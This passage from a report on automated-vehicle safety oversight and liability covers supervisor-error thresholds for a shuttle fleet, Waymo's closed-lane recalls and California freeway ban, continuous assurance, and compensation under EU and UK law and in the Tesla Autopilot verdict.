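4. Report a crossed threshold to whoever can act on it, including the regulator where the law requires this.
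5. Restrict the service, or suspend it, until the cause is clear.
6. Correct the cause.
7. Test whether the correction worked, and update the assurance case before lifting the restriction.

They set one threshold for each of the three aims:

| Aim | What the company counts | Threshold | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Breaches of the Stops requirement | Seven in a week | The manufacturer freezes updates and reviews every breach. |
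| Calibrated trust | Answers to 80 simulated requests a month, half safe and half unsafe | Six unsafe requests approved, or nine safe ones refused | A second supervisor must agree to every approval. |
| Legal accountability | Departures from normal driving rules with no approver's name in the log | One | The shuttles stop making that kind of departure. |

The fleet averages two breaches of Stops a week, about half of what the requirement allows. At that rate, it would reach the threshold of seven in a week by chance only about once in four years. If a bad update raised the average to eight, the fleet would probably reach the threshold in the first week. Without the threshold, the update could run for six months before the fleet used up its yearly allowance of 200 breaches.

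The simulated requests appear in the supervisors' live queue and use altered recordings of the town's streets. Supervisors know that some requests are simulated but not which ones, and approving a simulated request does not move a vehicle. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, with fake images of weapons. The 80 requests add about 1 per cent to the workload. If the team misses one unsafe request in 20 on average, which is the pass mark in the drill, it will approve six or more of the 40 unsafe simulated requests in only about 1.4 per cent of months.

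The third threshold has no margin for random variation. Every night, software compares the shuttles' driving records with the approval log, and if even one name is missing, the company has broken its Approval requirement.

#### What to report

UN Regulation No. 185 requires the manufacturer to monitor its vehicles in service and report to the approval authority. The manufacturer copies the reportable occurrences and deadlines from the adopted text into its contract with the shuttle company. The contract also requires the company to tell the manufacturer about each occurrence the same day, so that the manufacturer can report it.

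It is harder to decide when a decline in performance amounts to an unreasonable risk. In May 2026, SAE proposed guidance under which a deviation, degradation or limitation would count as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity showed this within the declared operating domain. Manufacturers would then not have to treat every late indicator signal as a danger. But measuring how often a failure happens takes time, and the failure may happen several times while the manufacturer waits. Reporting a serious near miss the first time would be safer.

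American recall law can also allow a delay. Part 573 of the federal vehicle safety rules gives a manufacturer five working days to report a safety defect, but the period normally starts only when the manufacturer determines that the defect exists.

### Waymo's freeway ban

Waymo's taxis in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway roadworks once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. Waymo described its response in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Its Field Safety Committee met on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how it dealt with closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day, and Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 8 June.

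Waymo found that the cars had failed to recognise the roadworks, had prioritised avoiding other hazards, or both. Its new software improved recognition, changed the priorities and slowed cars when they detected possible roadworks. Waymo began installing the software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

Koopman argued in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that a company that put safety first would have started investigating on 11 April, without waiting for more incidents. He counted this as Waymo's third quick fix that had led to further incidents and a recall, after its fixes for flooded roads and stopped school buses. For floods, according to NHTSA, Waymo had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy.

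Waymo's school bus fix is still in doubt. The company acknowledged in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its cars would stop for a school bus and then set off again while the bus's red lights were flashing. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the late-2025 update had worked. Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

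#### November 2026

Waymo recorded eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 6 November it updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Three days later, three cars entered lanes coned off for construction.

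The 9 November incident in the recall notice was probably the one on US Route 101 near Burlingame that prompted the state to act. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates the Burlingame incident to 5 November, which would put it before the update. But on 17 November, KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* placed it in the previous week, which fits the recall notice.

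In a separate incident, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. It drove briefly onto the shoulder, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It restricted the company's permits for public service and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman told KQED that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active work zones. He noted that the latest incidents occurred after the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action.

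The DMV has no power outside California, but Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. It had offered them in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Its cars kept running on city streets, and it kept testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel.

On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA. The first concerns closed freeway lanes and covers 4,488 vehicles. As of 30 November, Waymo had no remedy except to keep the cars off freeways. The second concerns junctions where a person directs traffic. It followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating the software to address this problem on 6 November, almost two weeks before filing the recall.

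| Event | Requirement it tested | Who had power to act |
|---|---|---|
| Cars enter closed freeway lanes | Reliability: staying out of places where the car may not drive | Waymo, anywhere; the DMV, in California |
| A car tries to pass a police traffic break | Reliability, and whether police can depend on the car to respond to them | The officer, on the spot; the DMV, through the permits; Waymo |
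| A car collides after it loses sight of an officer | Reliability at junctions under manual control | Waymo, by changing the software; NHTSA, through its powers over defects |
| Incidents continue after corrections | Legal accountability: whether anyone can make the company stop | The DMV, in California; NHTSA, nationally, through its powers over defects |

The ban was justified mainly because the earlier corrections had failed. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, and its cars crash much less often than human drivers. But that comparison excludes freeways, so it is a weak defence of freeway driving. A low average crash rate also doesn't show that road workers in closed lanes are safe.

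Waymo could not have known by 9 November whether its latest update worked. Eight incidents in 37 days is one every 4.6 days. If the update had made no difference, the cars would still have gone three days without an incident about half the time (e^(−3/4.6) ≈ 0.52). For 95 per cent confidence that the rate had fallen at all, Waymo would have needed about 14 days without an incident (3.0 × 4.6), assuming independent incidents and a steady amount of freeway driving. It would have been better to have specialists at the wheel for those 14 days.

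### Rechecking the case when something changes

A correction can also invalidate parts of the safety case. Companies mostly maintain these cases by hand, which is slow and error-prone, so parts can go out of date. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes *continuous assurance*, which links each claim to its evidence so that a change in one prompts a check of the other.

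The framework has three stages. During design, engineers model the system mathematically, check the model and link the results to claims in the assurance case. While the system runs, monitors check whether the assumptions behind those claims still hold, and reopen a claim if an assumption fails or confidence in the claim drops below a set level, such as 95 per cent. After an update or a persistent alert, the engineers sort the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, then decide which evidence to replace first, based on cost and how critical the claim is to safety. Software can rerun cheap checks, while people review the high-stakes claims.

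Such a monitor would have caught the shuttle company's faulty 30-second assumption on the first day and reopened all three branches of the case.

Abeywickrama and colleagues have built the design stage and tried it on a hypothetical robot that inspects a nuclear store. The robot visits four points in a fixed order and measures the radiation at each. It slows down if the dose passes one limit, and stops and waits for retrieval if the dose passes a second.

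The assurance case uses results from RoboChart, which describes the robot's behaviour for a model checker, and PRISM, which calculates how likely various outcomes are. When someone changes a PRISM property or gets a new result, a plugin automatically rewrites the matching part of the case. Engineers still have to link the RoboChart results by hand.

A PRISM model of the Stops requirement might give a halted shuttle a 60 per cent chance of clearing the lane in time by itself. Otherwise it alerts a supervisor, who has a 95 per cent chance of getting it moving in time. The total chance is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.95, or 98 per cent, which supports a claim of at least 97 per cent. If an update makes the shuttles more cautious, so that only 30 per cent clear the lane in time by themselves, the total falls to 96.5 per cent (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.95). Once an engineer has rerun PRISM with the new figure, the plugin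 puts the result into the case, and the result no longer supports the claim.

But somebody has to measure the 30 per cent and enter it, or the tool will keep producing a well-structured argument from an outdated number. The monitoring that would supply such numbers is part of the two stages that exist only as a design, so the robot example shows that automatic rewriting is possible but not that it keeps a working system safe.

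### Systems that check their own limits

Some changes happen too quickly for anyone to revise a document. Fisher and colleagues suggest *self-certification*, in which a system checks for itself whether it is still within the limits of its certification. To do this, it needs a *safety model*, which contains the limits and assumptions from the safety case, and a *self model*, which describes the system's parts and how each should behave.

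For example, the self model may specify that a sensor reports 20 times a second. If the rate drops to ten, the system can classify the sensor as faulty, then ignore it, use other sensors or alert a person. A sensor that reports on time but has lost its calibration is harder to detect, though the system might still do so if its self model describes what normal data look like.

The shuttles' safety model would include the ban on operating in snow and the half-second limit on video delay. Fisher and colleagues do not expect a system to recertify itself, so a shuttle caught in snow could not extend its own approval, even if that seemed sensible.

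Self-certification would not have helped the Waymos that failed to recognise roadworks, because each would have classified the road as an ordinary freeway within its limits. It might have helped a car that detected the cones but prioritised avoiding something else, if its safety model had ruled out driving in closed lanes.

### An update that makes supervisors worse

Six months after launch, the manufacturer releases an update that filters out bad proposals. In simulation, the share of unsafe proposals falls from one in 200 to one in 1,000. In its change review, the manufacturer finds no claim that the update would weaken. It then tries the update on four shuttles for two weeks and sees no breaches of Stops. The trial rules out only a glaring fault, because four shuttles would normally have just one breach every five weeks.

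After the full release, breaches across the fleet fall from two a week to one, and every departure from the rules is still logged with a person's name. But in the third month the supervisors approve ten of the 40 unsafe simulated requests, well above the threshold of six. They have learned that the new proposals are nearly always good and have stopped checking them properly. The drill would probably not have revealed this, because supervisors expect trouble during it.

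The company tells the manufacturer the same day, and the manufacturer informs the agency. The obvious response is to go back to the old software, but the company first works out what would happen over a year of 100,000 requests if the supervisors really miss a quarter of unsafe proposals:

| Situation | Unsafe proposals | Share that supervisors miss | Unsafe approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 500 | 5% | 25 |
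| Now | 100 | 25% | 25 |
| After a return to the old software | 500 | 25% | 125 |
| New software, with supervisors back to normal | 100 | 5% | 5 |

The supervisors' decline has cancelled out the software's improvement. Going back to the old version would make things five times worse, because the supervisors would not immediately return to their old habits. The company therefore keeps the update and applies the restriction it agreed on before launch, which requires a second supervisor to agree to every approval.

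If the two supervisors' mistakes were independent, about 6 per cent of unsafe proposals would get past both. They probably aren't independent, since both supervisors have become complacent for the same reason, so the true figure is between 6 and 25 per cent. The restriction also doubles the workload. With four supervisors, about 4 per cent of requests would wait more than ten seconds, and the company allows only 1 per cent. Adding the fifth person, who is normally on call, cuts this to 0.9 per cent but leaves nobody in reserve for a passenger who falls ill.

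To correct the problem, the company retrains the supervisors and doubles the number of simulated unsafe requests to 80 a month. Before the update, the team saw about 82 unsafe requests a month, of which 42 were real. The update cut the total to 48, and the extra simulations raise it to 88.

The company decides in advance to lift the restriction only if the supervisors, each answering the simulated requests alone, approve no more than three of the 80 unsafe ones in total. A team that still missed one in ten unsafe requests would meet that limit only about 4 per cent of the time. In the next month, the team approves two. The company sends the results to the manufacturer, which updates the safety case and informs the agency before the second supervisor stands down. The manufacturer also adds a check to its change review for whether an update will alter what supervisors see or how often they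 see something dangerous.

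## Establishing liability after harm

Even with better proposals and retrained supervisors, the shuttle company can expect about five unsafe approvals a year, and automatic braking may not always prevent harm. Suppose that on a bright winter morning a shuttle gets stuck behind a removal van and asks to cross the solid line. A supervisor approves, and ten seconds later the shuttle hits an oncoming cyclist, who breaks her wrist and misses two months of work. Her injury and lost earnings are valued at £30,000.

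Working out who pays takes five steps:

1. Secure the records before anyone deletes or overwrites them.
2. Establish who or what was in control.
3. Identify a defect in the product or a fault in somebody's conduct.
4. Prove that it caused the injury.
5. Apportion responsibility and pay.

A gap at one step can block the later ones. If nobody saved the camera footage, nobody can show whether the cyclist was in view when the supervisor approved. Then even a proven fault in the supervisor's screen might not count as a cause of the broken wrist.

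### Negligence, defects and crimes

A claim in *negligence* concerns the defendant's conduct. The cyclist must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a foreseeable kind of harm. She must show that each is more likely than not. The duty is easy to establish, because anyone who runs vehicles on a road owes one to other road users. Carelessness is harder to prove, because the evidence is in the files of the company and the manufacturer, such as records of how the control room was staffed or how the cameras were tested.

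Under *strict product liability*, a manufacturer can be liable no matter how careful it was. The cyclist must prove that the shuttle was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. But a defect in driving software may be as hard to prove as carelessness, and this kind of claim is no use against a company that only operated the shuttle.

A prosecutor must prove *criminal responsibility* beyond reasonable doubt. A supervisor might be charged with failing to take reasonable care at work, since she lacks a user-in-charge's immunity. A British company commits corporate manslaughter only if a gross breach of its duty of care causes a death, and the way senior managers ran its activities was a substantial part of that breach. The cyclist does not have to prove anything in a criminal case, but she may not receive any money from it. A conviction would still help her in a civil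 claim, because an English civil court treats it as proof of the offence unless the defendant can show otherwise.

### What the vehicle records

SAE International's *J3197_202107 Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) notes that if a car has no driver, its driving system may hold the only record of a collision. The UN rules therefore require a *data storage system for automated driving*, which TRL, a British transport research company, compares to an aircraft's black box. The storage system logs whether the automated system was in control, began an emergency manoeuvre or prompted the user-in-charge to take over, and the time of each event. In a car that shares the driving with a person, these entries would usually settle the second step.

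Without images, the recorded data do not show what was happening in the street. A May 2026 proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), made images mandatory from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. The final version of Regulation No. 185, in June, made further changes to the recording specifications, according to GlobalAutoRegs, so manufacturers need to check the adopted text for the exact list and intervals. The proposed guidance would also make the data retrievable through an interface that follows a public standard, whether the data are in the vehicle or elsewhere. Without such an interface, an injured person might depend on the manufacturer to read its own data.

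In the cyclist's case, 14 seconds of images would miss the most important moment, when the supervisor approved the crossing. She did so ten seconds before the impact, three seconds before the images would begin. None of the entries that TRL describes would name her or show what was on her screen in an office several miles away. The images also would not show how the software interpreted what was in front of the camera. The company needs its own log to record this information.

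### Europe's new Product Liability Directive

If the accident had happened in an EU country, the cyclist might have been able to seek compensation under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a 1985 law. It covers products placed on the market or first used from 9 December 2026. Some summaries say "after 9 December", but a correction published in May 2026 includes that day. The 1985 law still covers older products.

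#### What counts as a defective product

Software is now explicitly a product, except for free, open-source software supplied outside a business. A digital service counts as a component if the product needs it to perform one of its functions, so a map feed that the shuttles need for steering would count.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or "that a person is entitled to expect". A court must consider all the circumstances, including the instructions, foreseeable use, the product's ability to learn after sale, and any recall. A later, better version does not by itself make the earlier one defective.

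The court judges the product as it was when it left the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer that can still send updates still has control. The manufacturer is therefore liable for a bad update sent two years after the sale, though it may not be under Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987.

#### Who is liable

The manufacturer is liable, and so is the maker of a defective component. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the cyclist can also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If there is no importer or representative, she can claim against the company that stores and ships the product. A distributor becomes liable if it cannot identify one of these companies, or its own supplier, within a month of her request. None of these companies can limit its liability to her by contract.

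An operator is not on the list, but anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as a manufacturer. The shuttle company came close to doing this when it wrote its exception for dead traffic lights. If it had activated the exception without the manufacturer's agreement and created a new hazard, a court might have treated the company as the manufacturer.

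#### How records decide the case

The cyclist still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But once she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate and must take account of trade secrets. The court can also require the evidence in a form that she can easily understand, which matters when the evidence is raw sensor data.

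Article 10 then lets her rely on *presumptions*, which the court accepts unless the defendant disproves them:

| What the cyclist establishes | What the court presumes | Records that could help the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer failed to disclose relevant evidence | The shuttle was defective | Complete files that staff can find |
| The shuttle broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The shuttle was defective | Test results for that version of the software |
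| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm | The shuttle was defective | Sensor data that reveal another cause |
| The shuttle was defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm | A reconstruction in which a sound shuttle also hits her |
| Proof is excessively difficult, for example because the technology is complex, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both | A clear safety case, with evidence that such a defect is unlikely |

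Suppose the cyclist claims that the shuttle cannot see people in low sun. If the manufacturer has simulation results for that software version, checked against track tests on sunny mornings, it can use them to argue that the cameras work as well as anyone could expect. If it has lost the results, the court presumes a defect, and the manufacturer has to prove without them that the shuttle was safe.

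Good records can also cause a defendant to lose the case, since the cyclist's lawyer will find any warning about low sun that nobody followed up. This risk tempts manufacturers to record less. The directive only partly removes that temptation, because a defendant has to disclose only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". If a manufacturer never recorded the age of a supervisor's video, it has nothing to disclose, and the cyclist would have to argue that proof was excessively difficult.

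#### Ways to escape liability

A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it did not put the product on the market, that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market, or that the defect resulted from obeying the law. It cannot use the second defence if software under its control, or the lack of an update needed for safety, caused the defect.

A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that the science of the day could not have revealed the defect. Makers of machine-learning systems will be tempted to use this defence because faults in those systems can be very hard to find. But the defence fails if anyone could have discovered the defect, even if the manufacturer did not. For example, published research on how low sun blinds cameras would probably defeat it in a case involving that fault.

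The cyclist has three years to sue, starting when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and which company was liable. Her right to claim normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. A shuttle sold in January 2027 could therefore lead to a claim in late 2036, so 39 months is far too short a time to keep test records.

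#### Whether member states are ready

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. The law firm Jones Day's survey, *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, found that only Hungary had done so by June 2026. Ten others had published drafts, and the remaining 16 had done neither. Some will have acted since then. Delay matters to injured people because a directive does not by itself let one private party sue another. In a country that is late, the cyclist would have to rely on the old national law, which judges should interpret as consistently with the directive as they can.

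The national drafts also differ, although the directive is supposed to produce the same level of protection everywhere. According to Jones Day, Sweden interprets the presumptions as effectively reversing the burden of proof. Finland would not allow the defence that science could not have revealed the defect, while Sweden and Germany would keep it. The directive does not define "excessive difficulties" or "obvious malfunction", so courts will have to decide how much the presumptions help.

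### When the insurer pays first

Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 spares the victim most of this work. If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the people it injures. The cyclist has to show that the shuttle was driving itself and caused her injury, but not that it was defective or that anyone was careless. If she was partly to blame, she receives less. If a court found her 20 per cent responsible because she was riding too fast, she would get £24,000 instead of £30,000.

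The insurer can then recover what it paid the cyclist from anyone else who was liable to her, such as the manufacturer. Two companies that can afford experts argue over the technical questions after the cyclist has received her money.

The argument can take years, however. The cyclist has three years to claim, and the insurer has two years to sue the manufacturer once the amount is settled. If she claims at the last moment and negotiations take a year, the insurer could sue six years after the accident. The shuttle company and the manufacturer therefore supplement their 39-month rule with a duty to keep every record of a journey in which someone is hurt until all the claims have ended.

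The 2018 Act has not helped anyone yet, because the government has not listed any vehicles under it. If the shuttle had hit the cyclist during the pilot, before it was listed or authorised, she would have had to prove negligence or a defect. The company would have had motor insurance, but the insurer would have been entitled to wait until somebody established that the company was liable.

### The Autopilot verdict

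The best-known American case shows how much records and the apportionment of fault can matter. Like Ford's BlueCruise, Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed but needs a driver who watches the road. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using it in his Model S on a country road in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

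The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out largely undisputed facts. McGee had pressed the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's 45 mph limit on that road. The car detected the stop sign, the SUV and a pedestrian, but did not sound an alert or brake. McGee admitted he would have seen the junction if he had been looking, and that he knew it was his job to stop.

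McGee settled with the victims separately. They argued that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to the roads it was designed for, used a camera to check that drivers were watching, and made the car brake for obstacles outside its lane. In August 2025, a jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. Hanson Bridgett, a law firm, gives the full award to Benavides Leon's parents, and Tesla (2025) gives Angulo's in its request for a new trial. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports what Tesla owes:

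| | Full damages | Tesla's share |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's family | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Dillon Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | | $200 million |
| Total | | About $243 million |

*Punitive damages* punish the defendant instead of compensating the victim, and here they make up more than four-fifths of the total. Tesla refused a $60 million settlement offer before the trial, according to Fortune (2025).

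Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. The cut would reduce the total to about $170 million. The appeal was still pending in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation that supports Tesla in the case.

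Under the EU directive, by contrast, a manufacturer's liability to a victim does not fall because a third party, such as a careless driver, was also to blame. If a court found the car defective, Tesla would owe the victims full compensation and would have to recover McGee's share from him. The EU rule is better for bystanders because a driver may be unable to pay a share as large as $86 million.

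#### The missing crash data

After the crash, the car's computer compiled a package of data showing what Autopilot had detected and done. The victims' lawyers began asking Tesla for the crash data in May 2023. Tesla maintained that it had never received the package. In late 2024, the lawyers' experts recovered it from the car's computer and found that the car had sent it to Tesla.

In the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Judge Bloom found that Tesla had searched for the data negligently but had not deliberately hidden or tried to destroy anything. She ordered Tesla to pay the costs its failure had caused, but refused to punish it by treating Autopilot as defective, partly because the victims had received the data well before the trial. Article 10 of the EU directive does not mention bad faith, so a European court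 might have presumed a defect after a similar failure if the data had stayed missing.

Florida courts also treat deliberate obstruction more harshly. In October 2025, a state judge penalised Tesla for withholding test records in a separate fatal crash case. The judge found that Tesla had acted wilfully or with deliberate disregard for court orders (CleanTechnica, 2025). According to *Tesla Sanctioned For Withholding Docs In Fatal Crash Case* (Bolado, 2025), Tesla had eventually produced 123,000 pages, but in a format the judge considered "virtually useless to the plaintiffs".

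#### What a maker owes when drivers trust too much

Tesla argues that McGee alone caused the crash because he ignored clear warnings and kept his foot on the accelerator, and that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented it. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) adds that punishing a company for offering one safety feature without several others will discourage it from offering any.

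This objection is reasonable for one of the three alleged defects, because a car that brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake for nothing, and the car behind may hit it. The objection is much weaker against restricting where Autopilot works. Tesla told drivers in its manual to use the steering feature only on highways and limited-access roads, but McGee could still switch it on elsewhere. Cadillac had been selling a system since 2017 that worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to monitor the driver.

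Tesla also knew more about McGee than carmakers usually know about their customers. In three months, Autopilot had registered 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and switching Autopilot on again. He had already had one strikeout on the day of the crash. Any carmaker can foresee that some drivers will trust a system too much, but Tesla had a record of McGee doing so repeatedly and did little to restrict him. In assurance-case terms, the driver's attentiveness was an assumption, and each strikeout was a defeater, or evidence that undermined it.

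Causation is the weakest part of the victims' case. One of their experts thought the restrictions Tesla introduced in a later recall would "probably" have suspended McGee from Autopilot that day. But the same expert conceded that McGee might have been distracted without Autopilot, and people also run that stop sign in ordinary cars.

The $242 million verdict against Tesla shows that a jury may hold a maker partly responsible for drivers' excessive trust in a system, if the maker could foresee and limit that trust, even when the driver admits fault. The verdict does not bind other juries, and jurors do not explain which of the alleged defects persuaded them. The result also depended on who was hurt. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers themselves, and that in most states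 a driver who was 67 per cent responsible would collect nothing. Tesla won the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking.

The shuttle company has similar knowledge about its supervisors, who did poorly on the simulated requests. If it had ignored those results and a shuttle had then hurt someone, they would have been the best evidence against it.

### The cyclist's claim, with and without the log

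By the time of the cyclist's accident, the shuttles were authorised and the 2018 Act applied. The supervisor's video had frozen six seconds before she approved the crossing. The manufacturer's cut-off should have disabled the approval button, but the cut-off failed. The shuttle's cameras also did not detect the cyclist in the low sun until it was too late to stop.

Suppose first that the company's log of the approval is intact, and then that the company never kept one:

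| Step | With the log | Without the log |
|---|---|---|
| Secure the records | The company hands over the log entry and the manufacturer's sensor data within five working days. | The company hands over the sensor data and a staff rota. |
| Establish control | The shuttle was driving itself, and a named supervisor had approved the crossing. | The shuttle was driving itself. Any of four supervisors may have approved the crossing, or none. |
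| Identify a defect or fault | The picture was six seconds old and the button still worked. Three requests were waiting because the company had left a shift unfilled. | The manufacturer blames a careless supervisor, and the company blames the video. |
| Prove causation | The cyclist was in view of the shuttle's cameras for five seconds before the approval, but not in the frozen picture. | The cyclist was in view of the cameras, but nobody can prove what the supervisor saw. |
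| Apportion and pay | The insurer pays £30,000 and recovers £22,500 from the manufacturer. | The insurer pays £30,000 and recovers nothing. |

The company can use the log to replay the scene to ten other supervisors, which strengthens the evidence on causation. All ten approve the crossing when they see the frozen picture, but nine refuse it when they see live video. The insurer and the manufacturer settle, with the manufacturer paying 75 per cent. The insurer pays the rest because the company had left a shift unfilled, which put the supervisor in a hurry. If nobody had been waiting, she might have noticed that a clock in the corner of the picture had stopped.

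The insurer has to pay the cyclist £30,000 whoever was at fault. Without that rule, she could have lost her claim because the log was missing. She would not have needed the supervisor's name, since the company employs all four supervisors and would be liable if any of them had been careless. But she would have needed to know how old the picture was, because its age shows that the supervisor may not have been careless and that the manufacturer's cut-off had failed.

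The name in the log matters more to the supervisors. Without the log, the police have to question all four supervisors, and the one who remembers a removal van becomes the obvious person to blame. She can't show that her screen had frozen, so she could become the moral crumple zone for a fault in the manufacturer's equipment. With the log, the police need to question only her, and the entry that identifies her also shows that her screen had frozen, which explains her mistake.

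The missing log also protects the manufacturer. If the insurer thinks it has a one-in-three chance of recovering £22,500, its claim is worth £7,500, which is probably less than the experts would cost. The insurer drops the claim, and the manufacturer never finds out that the cut-off failed, so the approval button will still work the next time a supervisor's picture freezes.
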